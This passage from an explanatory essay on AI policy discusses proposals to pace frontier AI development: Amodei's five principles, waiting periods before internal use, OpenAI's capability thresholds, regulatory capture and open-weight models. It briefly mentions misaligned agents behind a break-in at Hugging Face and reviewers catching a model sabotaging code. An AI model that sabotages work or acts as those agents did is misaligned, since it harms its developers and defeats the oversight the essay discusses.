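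Gan argues that audits of this kind might make companies safer without slowing them down. In Gan's model of three laboratories, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent when each laboratory raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent. It would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond by raising the share devoted to capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety effort and a common limit on research, the chance is about 4 percent. The inputs are hypothetical, but the model illustrates how safer technology can make speed more attractive.

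### Amodei's proposals

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools matter because a government can't enforce a limit on work inside companies unless it can see that work.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the idea in September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents could do. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, as some bank supervisors work inside banks, and called for coordination among companies and between governments. In November, he turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies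 at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

| Principle | What companies would have to accept | Likely effect on the race to release |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use | Small, if the developer can then go ahead |
| Testing and audits | Government or licensed testers who can block a release or internal training | Releasing an unsafe model early stops being an option |
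| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with the same kind of access as employees | Little direct effect, but testing can start months earlier |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | Small, because the model can still go on sale |
| Capability thresholds | No training or release beyond a threshold without matching gains in safety | Less reason to reach the threshold before the safeguards are ready |

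A rule that let reviewers block a release would make the most difference to them. Today, an evaluator that runs out of time can only decline to give an opinion, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer can launch anyway. If a release needed the evaluator's approval, unfinished tests would delay the launch.

Evaluators inside the company could help by studying training methods and early checkpoints, so that fewer questions remained when the model was finished. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. A month later, METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Outsiders would have found this very hard to measure in a few days before a launch.

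### Waiting before internal use

The speed limit Amodei wants in law would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. It would not directly delay public releases. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts only 14 days.

Delaying only a model's public release would reduce the developer's sales but let it use the model for research at once. If the law delayed only internal use, the developer could sell the model immediately, but its research would slow. A rival could then buy access on launch day and use the model to build its own next model while the original developer was still waiting, unless the law covered every company's research. If both waits started on the same day, reviewers could examine the model before it reached customers or helped to build anything else.

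An internal wait would slow AI development less than one might expect, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They and Lifland both used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their similar results are not independent evidence.

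The statistician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day promise so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from far more dangerous AI, so waiting 14 days each time would add 84 days. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By these estimates, even the longer wait would provide only a fraction of that time.

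Short waits can still help reviewers, who may need only two weeks to notice that a model is sabotaging code. The law would also have to define "significantly more capable". If the limit were a test score 10 points above that of the last reviewed model, a developer could make two 9-point gains and never wait, unless the law required the gains to be counted together.

### OpenAI's shared standards

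OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, called for national and international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI asked governments to set shared safety requirements for "when and how development should slow or stop".

On November 30, OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligent system may become, and proposed that developers prove their safeguards are sufficient before they cross each new capability threshold. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The education writer Stephen Downes dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

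Such a threshold works like a minimum standard that becomes stricter as models improve. Developers would still compete to reach it, but they would gain nothing by reaching it before their safeguards were ready. This is true only if everyone measures the threshold the same way.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using perplexity along with other measurements. Developers would agree not to pass a set score until they had met a concrete goal, such as finding a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that scores per token are not comparable, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do.

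Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, with a total error of 200. One splits the passage into 250 tokens and has an average error of 0.8 per token. The other splits it into 400 and has an average error of 0.5, so it looks much stronger and would reach the limit sooner. Dividing the total error by the number of characters gives both models 0.2. This corrects for the different token counts, but developers would also have to use the same text and make sure that no model had seen it in training.

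### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He meant that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. The concern is reasonable, because many compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. Audits and paperwork costing $20 million a year would be 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 4 percent for one that earns $500 million.

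Limiting the rules to frontier companies would exempt most small firms. It would not help a start-up that is about to become a frontier developer, so a government could pay for the start-up's first reviews or provide the testers.

Companies may support regulation because it protects both the public and their profits. In Qi's game, the standard that is best for society raises each firm's profit by a quarter. Amodei's or Altman's motives therefore don't show whether their proposals are good. It matters more whether people without a stake in the result set the tests, and whether a newcomer with equally good safeguards could pass them.

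Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. Gan notes that American guidance calls for weighing the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standards work against the damage to competition. An agreement on safety tests would be easier to defend than one on prices or output. An agreement to postpone releases is harder to classify, since customers would have to wait for better products. A law requiring the delay would largely avoid this problem, because companies would not be making an agreement with each other.

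Having fewer developers is a more radical remedy, which some models of the race support. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers make society better off in some circumstances, because firms put a smaller share of their resources into speed when there are fewer of them. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

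A merger would also leave customers with less choice and give fewer people control over a powerful technology. Altman has warned against such concentration while supporting independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A common rule could reduce the risk more than a merger would. When Gan keeps all three laboratories but makes them follow the rule that is best for them jointly, the risk falls to 6 percent. If the rule can delay the most advanced AI by no more than 12 months, the risk is 47 percent, which is still lower than with two laboratories racing.

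Limiting each firm's resources, for example by restricting chips, has a less predictable effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they also make a catastrophe more likely depends on the number of firms. The same limit on chips could therefore reduce the danger in one market and increase it in another.

Their paper also considers a cautious public developer, which can help in some circumstances. An invented example shows why it might not always help. Suppose three equal firms are racing, and AGI from any of them carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. A public laboratory then joins, with a one-in-four chance of winning and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it does. If the private firms don't change their behaviour, the overall risk falls to 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 10 = 32.5 percent. But a new competitor may make them hurry, and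 if that raises the risk from their AGI above 50 percent, the overall risk will exceed the original 40 percent.

### Developers outside the rules

A national law can cover every model sold in the country, including foreign ones. American developers would then face no disadvantage at home, but a Chinese rival could still release sooner elsewhere. American companies could do the same, and Qi warns that developers may launch early in countries without a standard. Amodei would combine the rules with chip export controls, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But Lifland doubts that domestic rules alone can gain enough time.

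These rules are harder to apply to open-weight models, because people can download the weights from a country without such rules. A government could forbid hosting companies to offer a model that has failed the required tests, which would protect their customers but would not stop people from running the model privately. It could also require developers in its jurisdiction to complete the review before publishing weights, even if it allows hosted models to launch under supervision.

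Economic models differ on whether openness itself would slow the race. In Qi's game, a trailing firm that gives its model away makes the leader hurry, because the leader wants to earn as much as it can before the free alternative arrives. Gan finds that openness can remove the reason to race, but only if every laboratory immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable, so that none can get ahead. Publishing a finished model's weights reveals much less, and usually happens after the developer has used the underlying research to get ahead.
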